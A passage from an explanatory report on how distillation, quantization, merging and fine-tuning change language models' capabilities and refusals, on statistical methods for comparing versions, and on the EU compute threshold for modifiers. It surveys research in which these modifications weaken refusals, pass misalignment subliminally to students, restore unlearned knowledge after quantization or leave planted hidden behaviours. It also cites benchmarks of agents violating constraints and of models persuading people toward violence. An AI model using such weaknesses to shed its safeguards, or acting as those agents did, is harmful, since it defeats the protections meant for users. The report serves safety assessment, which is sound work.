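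The 32-billion-parameter student, with about a twentieth of R1's parameters, reached roughly 90% of R1's scores. The smallest student did much worse, especially at programming, but still beat GPT-4o's 9.3% in mathematics. Some of this ability came from the models that DeepSeek started with. To test how well such a model could do without a teacher, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps. It scored 47.0% in mathematics, far below the distilled version's 72.6%.

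DeepSeek trained the student models without reinforcement learning and expected that adding it would raise their scores substantially. The student models' scores at release are therefore a poor upper bound on what they could do after further training.

Experiments from 2026 also found clear gains, though with small student models. Budathoki and colleagues distilled students with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and their instruction-following scores rose from 20–22 to about 29–30. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models made from them by distillation and other training. The reasoning models averaged 70.8% on a mathematics test, up from 49.8% for the chat models.

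An assessor should therefore look at two earlier models, the teacher and the one whose weights the student started from. If serious testing found that neither could do a dangerous task, the student probably can't either, though it might do better than both by combining its own knowledge with the teacher's way of reasoning. If the teacher could do the task, the student needs its own test, even if it is twenty times smaller.

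### Whether refusals pass to a student

Developers usually check whether a student model has kept the teacher's skills, but *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that they tend not to check what happened to its safety behaviour.

A teacher model's good safety score may depend on an external risk-control system, which distillation cannot copy. DeepSeek tested R1 with and without such a system. R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of risky questions without the system and 8.5% with it. When the questions contained jailbreaks, the rates were 85.9% without the system and 4.3% with it. A student trained on R1's answers comes without the system, so only the higher figures are relevant to it, and even those were measured on a different set of weights.

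Distillation can weaken any refusals that the student's starting model already had. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, compared the six R1 students with ordinary chat versions of the models they were built from. Four students were worse at recognising risky content, by up to 9.8 percentage points, and two were better. On questions that a model should refuse, four students gave fewer harmful answers than their counterparts, while the other two gave a few where their counterparts had given none. The researchers suggest that the students that improved had started with weak safety training or little Chinese text, so the new data added something they lacked. Kini and colleagues found a much larger loss on adversarial prompts, where distillation cut the share that the models handled safely from 80% to 20%.

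Budathoki and colleagues found that the format of the training text can greatly affect how safe a distilled model is. They distilled three small chat models on Dolly, one of the harmless datasets that Qi and colleagues had used for fine-tuning. One version of the training text included the special markers that normally separate the user's messages from the model's, and the other was plain text. On one test, Gemma's rate of complying with unsafe requests rose from 16.0% to 51.4% with the markers, but only to 19.2% with plain text. On another test, Llama's rate rose from 12.2% to 39.8% with the markers and to 29.8% without them. These were the worst results for each model, and many of the other changes were small.

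Giving the markers to both the student and the teacher seems to matter more than the format the student sees, although the researchers mainly blame the format. In their results, no compliance rate rose by more than 2.3 points when only the student or only the teacher received the markers. Distillation was not clearly worse than ordinary fine-tuning, which did about as much damage to Gemma and Qwen with the same data and markers, though less to Llama. An assessor can reasonably treat distillation into an existing chat model as fine-tuning with an extra source of uncertainty.

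Adding a safe teacher's refusals to the training data doesn't always make a student safer. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes students that became less safe after training on refusals by OpenAI's o1-mini, even though jailbreaks worked on the teacher only 3.1% of the time. The paper suggests that distillation may have magnified the teacher's small flaws, although the students may also have lost safety training they already had. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), by contrast, training on safety data from another model raised the safety of one R1 student by 25.3% but weakened its reasoning.

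A student may also learn what a careful refusal looks like without learning to weigh the request. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that whether R1's 8-billion-parameter Llama student refused depended heavily on the first sentence of its reasoning. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the decision developed more gradually. The difference may arise because the student learned to imitate R1's written reasoning, but the two models differ in many other ways.

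### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student can pick up a trait from data that seems to have nothing to do with it. They called this "subliminal learning". Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
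3. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. The student, which never sees the system prompt, trains on the remaining lists.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student names cats more often than before. The effect appeared in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A liking for cats is harmless, but *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites experiments in which misalignment passed to students in the same way.

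Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the starting model that teacher and student shared. A short calculation shows why that could matter. Let θ₀ be the shared weights, and let the teacher's weights be θ₀ + εd, where d is the direction of the change that gave it the trait and ε is the size of that change. Let J be a table of how strongly each output depends on each weight. For small changes, the teacher's outputs then differ from the original's by εJd. A student that starts at θ₀ and takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference changes its weights by δ = ηεJᵀJd, where η is the step size. The part of that change that points in the teacher's direction is

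d·δ = ηε‖Jd‖²

which can't be negative, whatever the prompts were about. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds that a small enough step with a positive d·δ always brings the student closer to the teacher. If the student had started from other weights, the same direction d could mean something quite different, and the argument would fail. Cloud and colleagues accordingly found no transfer between models that began from different random weights.

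Later work found that a shared starting model makes the effect much stronger but isn't strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small Pythia models, which come in versions with different random initial weights or a different order of training data. They compared students of teachers that favoured a particular animal with control students whose teachers had no such preference. The first column of figures gives the share of runs in which a student favoured the animal more than any control did, and the second gives the median increase in those runs.

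| What teacher and student had in common before the experiment | Runs that beat every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same pre-trained model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

These students learned from written numbers. With on-policy distillation, where the teacher's probabilities guide the student, the preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, and sharing a starting model gave no consistent advantage. This result is more relevant to current practice because developers increasingly use on-policy distillation in post-training. But the traits were mostly fondness for animals, and most of the detailed tests used a model with 160 million parameters. The strongest transfer through numbers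 also often required so much training that the student's general language ability declined.

Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. In their experiments it depended on the size of the LoRA adapter and on the system prompt, and it disappeared with full fine-tuning. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt. Tang and colleagues did get transfer with full fine-tuning, so the title of Nief and colleagues' paper is too strong, although the sensitivity to settings seems real. A forum post, *measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices*, also calls the effect brittle and notes that nobody can yet reliably predict which traits a training run will pass on.

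Inspecting the training data therefore cannot rule out an inherited trait. If the teacher has a worrying propensity, assessors need to test the student for it, especially when both began as the same model. As with emergent misalignment, the test should include prompts that resemble the training data.

### Quantization and capability

To quantize a model, software divides the weights into groups, chooses a step size for each group and rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of that step. In a common scheme with N bits per weight,

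step = (largest absolute weight in the group) / 2^(N−1)

If the weight with the largest absolute value in a group is −0.8, the 4-bit step is 0.8/8 = 0.1, so a weight of 0.32 becomes 0.3. With 8 bits the step is 0.8/128 = 0.00625, and the same weight becomes 0.31875. Methods such as GPTQ and AWQ use sample text to reduce the damage that rounding does to the model's outputs, so two 4-bit files of one model can contain different weights.

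Rounding to 8 bits barely reduces a model's capability, and rounding to 4 bits usually reduces it a little. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) measured how well compressed copies of three small chat models predicted the originals' answers to harmless prompts. The average probability per word fragment changed by at most about 0.2% with 8 bits and fell by 4% to 13% with a standard 4-bit format. So if the original failed a dangerous-capability test by a wide margin, a quantized copy will very probably fail too, unless the original failed because of unlearning.

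### Refusals after quantization

A quantized model can still write well while refusing far fewer harmful requests. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of model and format, based on six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, the quality of ordinary answers held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of these nine were among the 11 files made with GPTQ or AWQ, all at 4 bits. Refusals fell most in a GPTQ copy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, but its score for answer quality rose by 8 points, so a company that checked only quality would probably have approved it. In the 8-bit files, the refusal rate changed by at most 2.6 points.

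Quantization can also make a model comply with fewer jailbreak prompts. Kaya gave 400 of them to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which complied with 45.0% at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. But the 4-bit model also refused more harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks. A Qwen model showed no clear change on the jailbreak prompts, but when Kaya forced its answers to begin cooperatively, the 4-bit copy was more likely to go on to produce harmful content. A newer Qwen model showed no significant change in either test.

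Kaya and Kadadekar tested the same Llama model, and their results seem to conflict. Two of Kadadekar's 4-bit copies refused direct harmful requests over 20 percentage points less often than the original did, but Kaya used jailbreaks and different files. Their results agree on Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format of the popular program llama.cpp. It changed refusal rates by under 3 points in all six of Kadadekar's models and had no clear effect on the two models that Kaya tested with it.

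Kaya's experiments suggest that the change in refusals depends on the particular pattern of rounding errors, rather than their size alone. Shuffling the errors among the weights, which keeps their size but destroys the pattern, produced changes that averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of every error reversed the change in behaviour, and making the errors larger or smaller changed it almost in proportion. Knowing that a file uses 4 bits is therefore not enough to predict whether the model will refuse more or less, so someone has to test that file.

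The comparison should use the refusal rate over many prompts, because single answers are unstable. Kaya found no significant change in the overall rates at 8 bits, but the verdict on 3% to 10% of individual prompts still changed. A model can also test as harmless at full precision and behave harmfully once quantized. The hospital supplier from the earlier example should therefore run its refusal tests on the final 4-bit file rather than on the fine-tuned model before compression.

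### Recovery of unlearned knowledge

Quantization to 4 bits can bring back knowledge that a developer thought it had removed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, applied several unlearning methods to models that had learned BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. When the method was also designed to preserve general usefulness, the models retained on average 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. With one method on the Harry Potter books, the figure rose from 13% to about 89%. Quantization to 8 bits did not restore the knowledge.

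Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how little unlearning changes the weights. Suppose unlearning moves the weight in the earlier example from 0.32 to 0.33. With 8 bits, the two values become 0.31875 and 0.33125, so they still differ. With 4 bits, both become 0.3, so the quantized weight is the same as it would be without unlearning.

That explanation is incomplete, because small changes survive rounding on average across a model's billions of weights. With a step of 0.1 and a change of 0.01, about one weight in ten crosses a rounding boundary and moves by a full 0.1. Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, trace much of the problem to the 16-bit format in which common unlearning software stores weights during training. Around 0.32, neighbouring values in this format are about 0.002 apart. A typical training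 step is nearer 0.00001, so a weight of that size rounds back to its previous value every time. In the two most widely used sets of unlearning software, 83% to 95% of the weights never moved. The weights that did move were close to zero, where the format is finer, and coarse 4-bit formats tend to erase such changes.

The fix is to round up or down at random, with odds that make the result correct on average. In one experiment, this cut the word-for-word recall score after 4-bit quantization from 30.2 to 0.09. The corrected model had unlearned too aggressively by then, but when training stopped earlier, the fix still reduced the rebound by about 92%. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) and *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) propose other methods that hold up better under quantization.

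Some unlearning may therefore survive compression, but a developer can't know without testing the compressed model. If an assessment relies on unlearning to keep hazardous knowledge out of an open-weight model, the developer should test 4-bit copies in several formats before release. Quantizing a model takes a single command, and the person who does it may not know that the model underwent unlearning.

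### Merging

The simplest merge is a weighted average of two models with the same architecture, usually two fine-tuned versions of one base model:

θ_merged = λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B

If a weight is 0.2 in model A and 0.6 in model B, then λ = 0.5 gives 0.4 and λ = 0.75 gives 0.3. Merging needs no training and takes little computing power.

Merging two models by averaging their weights can produce behaviour outside the range of both. For example, suppose a model has two weights and outputs their product. If model A has weights 1 and 4 and model B has 4 and 1, both output 4, but the merged model has weights 2.5 and 2.5 and outputs 6.25. Real models multiply and transform their weights through many layers, so good test results for both originals don't guarantee a good result for the merge. Merges of closely related models often work well, however.

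Whether a merged model keeps its safeguards seems to depend on its parents. In a 2024 paper subtitled *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hasan Hammoud and colleagues reported that an unsafe parent could pass its misalignment to the merged model. Results are better when all the parents are safe. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports that merges of specialised models built on Llama 2 complied with almost no direct harmful requests. That is encouraging, but Llama 2 is an old model family, and direct requests are an easy test because safety training handles them best.

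People also merge a chat model with its base model, which has had no safety training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) did this with Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B at many different ratios. As the base model's share grew, safety scores on a test of toxic language fell and then levelled off near the base model's score, between about 43% and 60%. Scores on questions about hazardous knowledge hardly moved, with Qwen staying between 60% and 62%. The paper argues that such a merge is "inherently at least as safe" as the base model, which anyone can already download. The measurements fit that claim reasonably well, but the example with two weights shows why merging doesn't guarantee it. Even if the claim were true, it wouldn't justify reusing the chat model's assessment for the merged model, because the base model would have failed the safety part.

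Merging can also repair safeguards. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes work that merged parameters to restore safety lost in fine-tuning. It recommends testing whether a merged model is equally safe across its different levels of ability, since an average score could hide a weakness.

Anyone who merges models needs to know the history of each parent model, including any without a published assessment. If all the parents scored very low on a dangerous-capability test, that is fair evidence that the merged model lacks the capability too. That evidence is weaker when the parents have complementary skills, such as chemistry in one and long-term planning in another, because combining skills is often the purpose of merging. The merged model needs its own refusal tests in any case.

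### Typical effects of each modification

The table includes fine-tuning for comparison. Its "Safeguards" column covers mainly trained refusals.

| Modification | Capability | Propensity | Safeguards | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | Better at the chosen task | Usually little change | Often weaker, by an unpredictable amount | Many studies, mixed results |
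| Fine-tuning on harmful data | Little gain if the original's training was thorough | Sometimes broadly harmful | Mostly lost | Strong on refusals, mixed on propensity |
| Distillation | Large gains, smaller in small students | Can pick up a teacher's traits, most easily from the same starting model | The starting model's refusals often weaken | Strong on capability, moderate on refusals, early on traits |
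| Quantization to 8 bits | Almost unchanged | Little studied | Refusal rate almost unchanged | Moderate, from small models |
| Quantization to 4 bits | Slightly lower, but unlearned knowledge may return | Little studied | Stronger, weaker or unchanged, depending on the file | Moderate, from small models |
| Merging | A mixture of the parents' abilities | Can pick up an unsafe parent's misalignment | Often survive if all parents are safe, weaker otherwise | Weak |

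## Measuring how far a modified version differs from the original

Fine-tuning often weakens refusals, but to find out how its own model changed, the hospital supplier has to compare the modified version with the original. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe three ways to do this in their study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. An assessor can compare the two models' general abilities, compare their answers to individual questions, or estimate the change from the resources used to make it. The study is about when a modified version should legally count as a new model, but the same measurements can also help an assessor judge which old test results still apply.

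### Comparing capability profiles

A capability profile gives a model one score for each of several broad abilities. Each score shows how demanding a task can get before the model usually fails. The method comes from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), which rates 16,108 test questions on 18 scales. As *Scales++* (2025) explains, GPT-4o rated each question from 0 to 5 on each scale, according to how much of that ability the question requires. A model that solves most logical reasoning questions up to level 3, and few above it, would score about 3 for that ability.

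The JRC study uses four broad domains, so each profile has four numbers. It considers two ways to measure the distance between the original's scores (o) and the modified version's scores (a):

L1 = |o₁ − a₁| + |o₂ − a₂| + |o₃ − a₃| + |o₄ − a₄|

L∞ = the largest of those four differences

Suppose the original scores (4, 4, 3, 3).

| Modified version | What changed | L1 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4, 3, 5) | One ability rose by 2 | 2 | 2 |
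| (4.5, 4.5, 3.5, 3.5) | All four rose by 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

If a model counted as new whenever its distance from the original was above 1, both versions would be new under L1, but only the first would be new under L∞.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer L1 because successive changes in the same direction add up. If one update raises the fourth ability from 3 to 4 and the next raises the third from 3 to 4, each update has an L1 of 1 and the two together have an L1 of 2. L∞ is 1 for each update and for both together. This is a good reason to use L1 for a model that changes in many small steps, provided that the developer always compares the new version with the one that was assessed. A developer who compares each version only with the previous one can miss a large total change with either distance.

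L∞ has some merit for judging risk, since a big jump in one ability may matter more than slight progress in all of them. Neither distance distinguishes gains from losses, so a model that lost two levels looks the same as one that gained two. Four domains are also very coarse, so a model could probably learn a lot about one pathogen without changing any score much.

### Comparing answers one by one

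The second method looks at whether the two models give the same answers to the same multiple-choice questions. Raw agreement is misleading here, because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on about 81% of the questions by chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement). They developed it to study what happens when AI models grade or train other models, and Pacchiardi and colleagues apply it to modified versions:

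CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For observed agreement, the assessor takes each question, multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option, adds the products, and averages the result over all questions. This is how often the models would agree if each picked an option at random according to its own probabilities. When every question has k options, the formula for chance agreement is

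p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(k − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. With four options and an average of 80% for both models, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3 ≈ 0.653. If the observed agreement is 0.90, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.71. A value of 0 means that the models agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and a negative value means that they agree less.

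CAPA reaches 1 only if both models are completely certain of the same answers, so an unchanged model can score well below 1 when compared with itself. In an extreme case, a model gives 80% probability to the right option on every four-option question and splits the rest evenly. Its observed agreement with itself is about 0.653, the same as the agreement expected by chance, so its CAPA is 0. An assessor should therefore calculate the original's CAPA with itself first and use that as the baseline. A simpler version of CAPA counts only the option each model chose. It gives 1 for identical answers, but Goel and colleagues found it less informative.

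Each of these methods can miss a change that the other detects. Suppose the original answers 800 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly. One modified version also solves 20 very hard questions that the original got wrong, and answers everything else as before. The simpler CAPA is still about 0.94, although the model's capability level may have risen a lot. Another version gets 100 questions wrong that the original got right, and 100 right that the original got wrong, spread evenly across difficulty levels. Its capability profile is unchanged, but CAPA falls to about 0.42.

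Pacchiardi and colleagues favour profiles for the legal question, because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by the wide range of tasks they can do, and because CAPA depends heavily on the choice of questions. That dependence can be useful when reusing a risk assessment, because an assessor worried about chemistry can compare the models' answers to chemistry questions.

Neither method, as the study describes it, measures propensities. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a propensity profile but leave it to future work. This is a serious gap because refusals and general tendencies are what fine-tuning most often changes by accident. Kadadekar tested a compressed Llama model that gave better answers but refused far less, and such a model could look acceptable on both measures.

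### Estimating the change from cost, compute and data

As a quicker alternative, the study considers proxies, which describe the modification instead of the resulting model. The table shows which ones it considers applicable.

| Modification | Money | Compute | Amount of data | Variety of data | "Strength" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, such as the number of weights changed |
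| Distillation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, including features of the teacher |
| Unlearning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pruning | Yes | Yes | Depends on the method | Depends on the method | Yes |
| Quantization | No | No | No | No | Yes, such as the number of bits |

Quantization uses too little money, compute or data to count under a rule based on any of those, so such a rule would never treat a quantized model as new, however much its refusals had changed. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) adds to the evidence that the number of bits isn't enough to measure the difference either. In five of eight comparisons between 4-bit GPTQ and AWQ models, changing only the sample text used for quantization reversed which method scored better.

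Whether a proxy predicts behaviour is something researchers have to test, and the study proposes a procedure:

1. Choose one type of modification, such as quantization, and the proxies that describe it, such as the number of bits.
2. Design experiments that vary those proxies systematically.
3. Run the experiments on several models.
4. Measure the distance between each original's capability profile and the modified version's.
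5. If the proxies predict that distance well enough, turn a limit on the distance into a limit on the proxies.

Pacchiardi and colleagues did not do this, and their example uses GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, which are all years old. They set no threshold for any of the three methods, which they consider a policy choice. The Joint Research Centre says its experts' work informed the Commission's guidelines, which use compute as the main criterion for downstream modifiers.

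One proxy may not work for everything. Removing refusals takes far less training than adding skills, for example, and *Lost in Refusal* found that weight changes of equal size can affect safety differently.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. It tests signals that take little compute and might predict a "negative flip", where the old version answers a question correctly and the new one doesn't. For example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, while Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. Across six updates and six benchmarks, the new model's confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, measuring how much the probabilities had changed between versions helped more often. No signal was best everywhere,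 and combining several rarely beat the best single one. But Sheng and Lu were predicting individual errors in fairly small models, which may be harder than predicting the total amount of change.

### Separating a real change from noise

A model's answers vary even when its weights stay the same. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) changed only the date in the system prompt. On average, between 2.7% and 15.9% of answers switched between right and wrong, depending on the model, while overall accuracy typically moved by only 2.3 points. An assessor who found that 10% of answers had switched after fine-tuning would need to know how many switch when the weights are unchanged.

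Refusals also vary from run to run. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each prompt 20 times on Llama 3.1 8B, changing the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. A single run matched the majority result for 92.5% of prompts, and three runs matched it for 95%.

Repeated runs can show which individual answers really changed. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) compared two pairs of small models by asking 2,000 questions ten times each. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. Yet results changed by more than the estimated noise on 21% of the questions for the Llama pair and 28% for the Qwen pair, many of them for the worse. Llama 3.1 did worse than its predecessor in physics, and Qwen 3 did worse in law. The evidence of losses is weaker for Qwen, because randomly swapping the labels of the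 two versions could produce as many. For the Llama pair, asking each question only once missed 42% of the real changes, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were noise.

The grading has to stay fixed as well. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five updates to models that grade essays, and none of the new versions passed a test of equivalence with the old one. Between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, scores shifted by about two-thirds of a grade step on each of five criteria. The rule for picking out the final answer can also change the score more than the modification does. When Singh changed that rule for one model's mathematics answers and left the answers unchanged, the score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. If the hospital supplier wants to compare its results with the developer's published ones, it should rerun the original model with its own grader.

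### Showing that two versions are equivalent

Failing to detect a difference is weak evidence that there isn't one. Suppose the original refuses 95 of 100 harmful prompts and the modified version refuses 90, because it no longer refuses seven that the original refused but now refuses two that the original didn't. A standard test finds no significant difference (p = 0.18). But the 95% confidence interval for the change in refusal rate runs from a drop of nearly 11 percentage points to a rise of about 1, so the result is compatible with a substantial drop.

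An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that nothing important changed. The assessor first sets a margin, such as 2 percentage points, and then has to reject two possibilities, that the modified version is worse by at least that much and that it is better by at least that much. This is called "two one-sided tests", or TOST. At the usual 5% significance level, a version passes if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

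The number of questions needed depends mostly on "churn", the share of questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. For two versions with the same true accuracy to have an 80% chance of passing, the test needs about

n = 8.6 × churn / margin²

With a churn of 12%, the median in Singh's data, and a margin of 2 points, the comparison needs about 2,600 questions. Singh gives a lower figure of 1,855, but that formula accounts for the chance of failing one of the two tests and not the other, so the chance of passing both with 1,855 questions would be about 60%. Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions.

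Published comparisons rarely meet this standard. Across 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals that Singh analysed, median churn was about five times the median change in accuracy. The two models scored the same in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 17% of answers went from right to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right. Singh also examined 16 public claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and found none for which a margin had been declared in advance. Many of these claims may still be true, since modern compression often does little damage, but the published evidence can't establish that they are.

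A margin that suits accuracy can be far too wide for safety. If a model's rate of dangerous answers rose from 0.01% to 1%, it would be a hundred times more likely to give one, but the change would still fall within a margin of 2 percentage points. For harms this rare, the assessor needs a limit on the failure rate itself.

### Ruling out rare failures

If a model fails with probability p on each prompt, and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly

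p = 3/n

After zero failures in 300 prompts, an assessor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to AI safety tests.

The original and modified versions can both pass a test without a failure and still differ in safety. If the original fails 0.05% of the time and the modified version 0.5%, both could get through 300 prompts without failing. Telling two failure rates apart takes many more prompts than setting an upper limit on one. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%.

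The rule also assumes that each prompt provides new information. Suppose the 300 prompts are 30 groups of ten paraphrases, with a correlation of 0.1 between answers in the same group. The usual correction divides 300 by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 158 independent prompts and raises the limit to roughly 1.9%. By the same reasoning, if an expert tries a hundred attacks, each building on the last, they count as one trial.

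The limit applies only to the kind of prompt in the test, so a clean result on standard questions would be little evidence against misalignment that appears only when prompts resemble the fine-tuning data. Kaur also recommends a positive control, running the same test on a model known to have the problem. The hospital supplier could make a private copy with the refusals removed. If the test finds nothing wrong with that copy, a clean result for the real product provides very little evidence that the problem is absent.

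### Testing for regressions between versions

Software engineers routinely rerun a fixed set of tests after each change to catch anything that has stopped working. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes the same for products built on language models. The set would contain core tasks and past failures, and run automatically whenever the model version, prompt templates or underlying documents change. The tests would check for problems such as new factual errors or weaker refusals, without requiring the same wording as before.

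*Alteron* (2026) describes a tool for measuring how far a modified text classifier differs from the original. Text classifiers are much simpler than chat models. In a small pilot covering retraining, distillation and quantization, the tool found 16 regressions in 81 comparisons. Quantization caused only one of them.

Comparisons of released chat models have found that newer versions behave better in some cases and worse in others. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested nine models and their successors in the same 40 scenarios. Its measure of misbehaviour fell in five pairs and rose in four, with the clearest increases for Grok (22.8 points) and GPT (14.9 points). *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested three snapshots of Gemini 2.5 Pro released between March and June 2025. The last was about 50 points less likely than earlier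 ones to try to persuade people of some extreme ideas, such as committing physical violence. This change was an improvement, but it meant that the earlier results no longer applied to a product with the same name a few months later.

It can be hard to tell whether the weights caused such a difference. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 biology prompts with different levels of risk. Claude Opus 4.7 was 65% worse than earlier versions at distinguishing the levels, on the study's measure, and no better at catching the riskiest prompts. But 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models had the same reason code, so the researchers think the refusals reflect Anthropic's online service more than the weights. If so, the result is poor evidence about how the weights would behave outside that service.

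### Finding changes that nobody thought to test for

A fixed set of tests can only detect the problems it was designed to detect. "Model diffing" instead compares the original and modified models directly to look for any differences.

The simplest approach uses only the models' outputs. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same 1,000 real user prompts. Another language model described the differences between each pair of answers, grouped similar descriptions and turned each group into a hypothesis, which the researchers checked on new prompts. For two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the method found undocumented changes in style, such as a rise in the share of answers with tables from 0.7% to 13.9%.

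The method also found harmful advice in a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, although the harmful advice appeared in only 3.4% of cases. It failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that its user was a woman. The assumption never appeared in the model's answers to those prompts, so no method based only on those answers could have detected it.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs the original and modified models on the same ordinary web text. At each position, it compares the scores the two models give to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), then counts which tokens fine-tuning has boosted most often. A model fine-tuned on documents about cakes may give "cake" a higher score even in text about something else, although it would almost never write the word there. In models with planted biases, a single pass found words related to more than a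 third of the biases. It missed many others, although the search wasn't targeted at any particular topic.

Researchers can also compare the features a model uses internally. The Transformer Circuits Thread, which publishes interpretability research, describes a 2024 method that tracked how these features changed during fine-tuning and identified those linked to planted hidden behaviours. The method requires two checkpoints of the same model and the data used to train them, which an outside assessor often won't have.

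Diff Mining needs only the output scores of two models that divide text into tokens the same way. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned open-weight model can usually get the original too, so they could use the method to guess what the fine-tuning data contained. This would help them choose test prompts that resemble the data.

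## The EU one-third-of-compute rule for those who modify another's model

To decide when someone who modifies another company's model takes on a developer's legal duties, the EU compares the compute used for the modification with the compute used to train the original. This test is much easier to apply than a comparison of the models themselves, which takes skill and can require thousands of prompts to detect rare failures. Nobody has to run either model. But compute is a poor guide to what happens to safeguards, because fine-tuning can remove them with very little compute.

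The test comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### A significant change, estimated from compute

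The Act does not specify when a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the model it modified. In the Commission's view, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Generality is the range of tasks a model can do competently. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harms, for example to public health or security, that the most capable models could cause.

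Few modifiers could measure such a change, so the Commission added an "indicative criterion" to its guidelines. It expects a significant change if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The word "indicative" suggests that a modification using less compute could still make a significant change. According to the Commission's question-and-answer page, however, a modifier takes on a provider's duties only in rare cases, when it has used more than a third of the original's compute, which makes the threshold the whole test. The guidelines are the fuller text and probably carry more weight, but a modifier that had relied on the simpler statement could reasonably object if the Commission later applied the broader test.

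A modifier may not know how much compute was used to train the original model, because developers often keep the figure private. If the modifier can't estimate it either, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk original and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. The Commission normally treats a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites the research group Epoch AI's count of at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP, with another 126 that might be.

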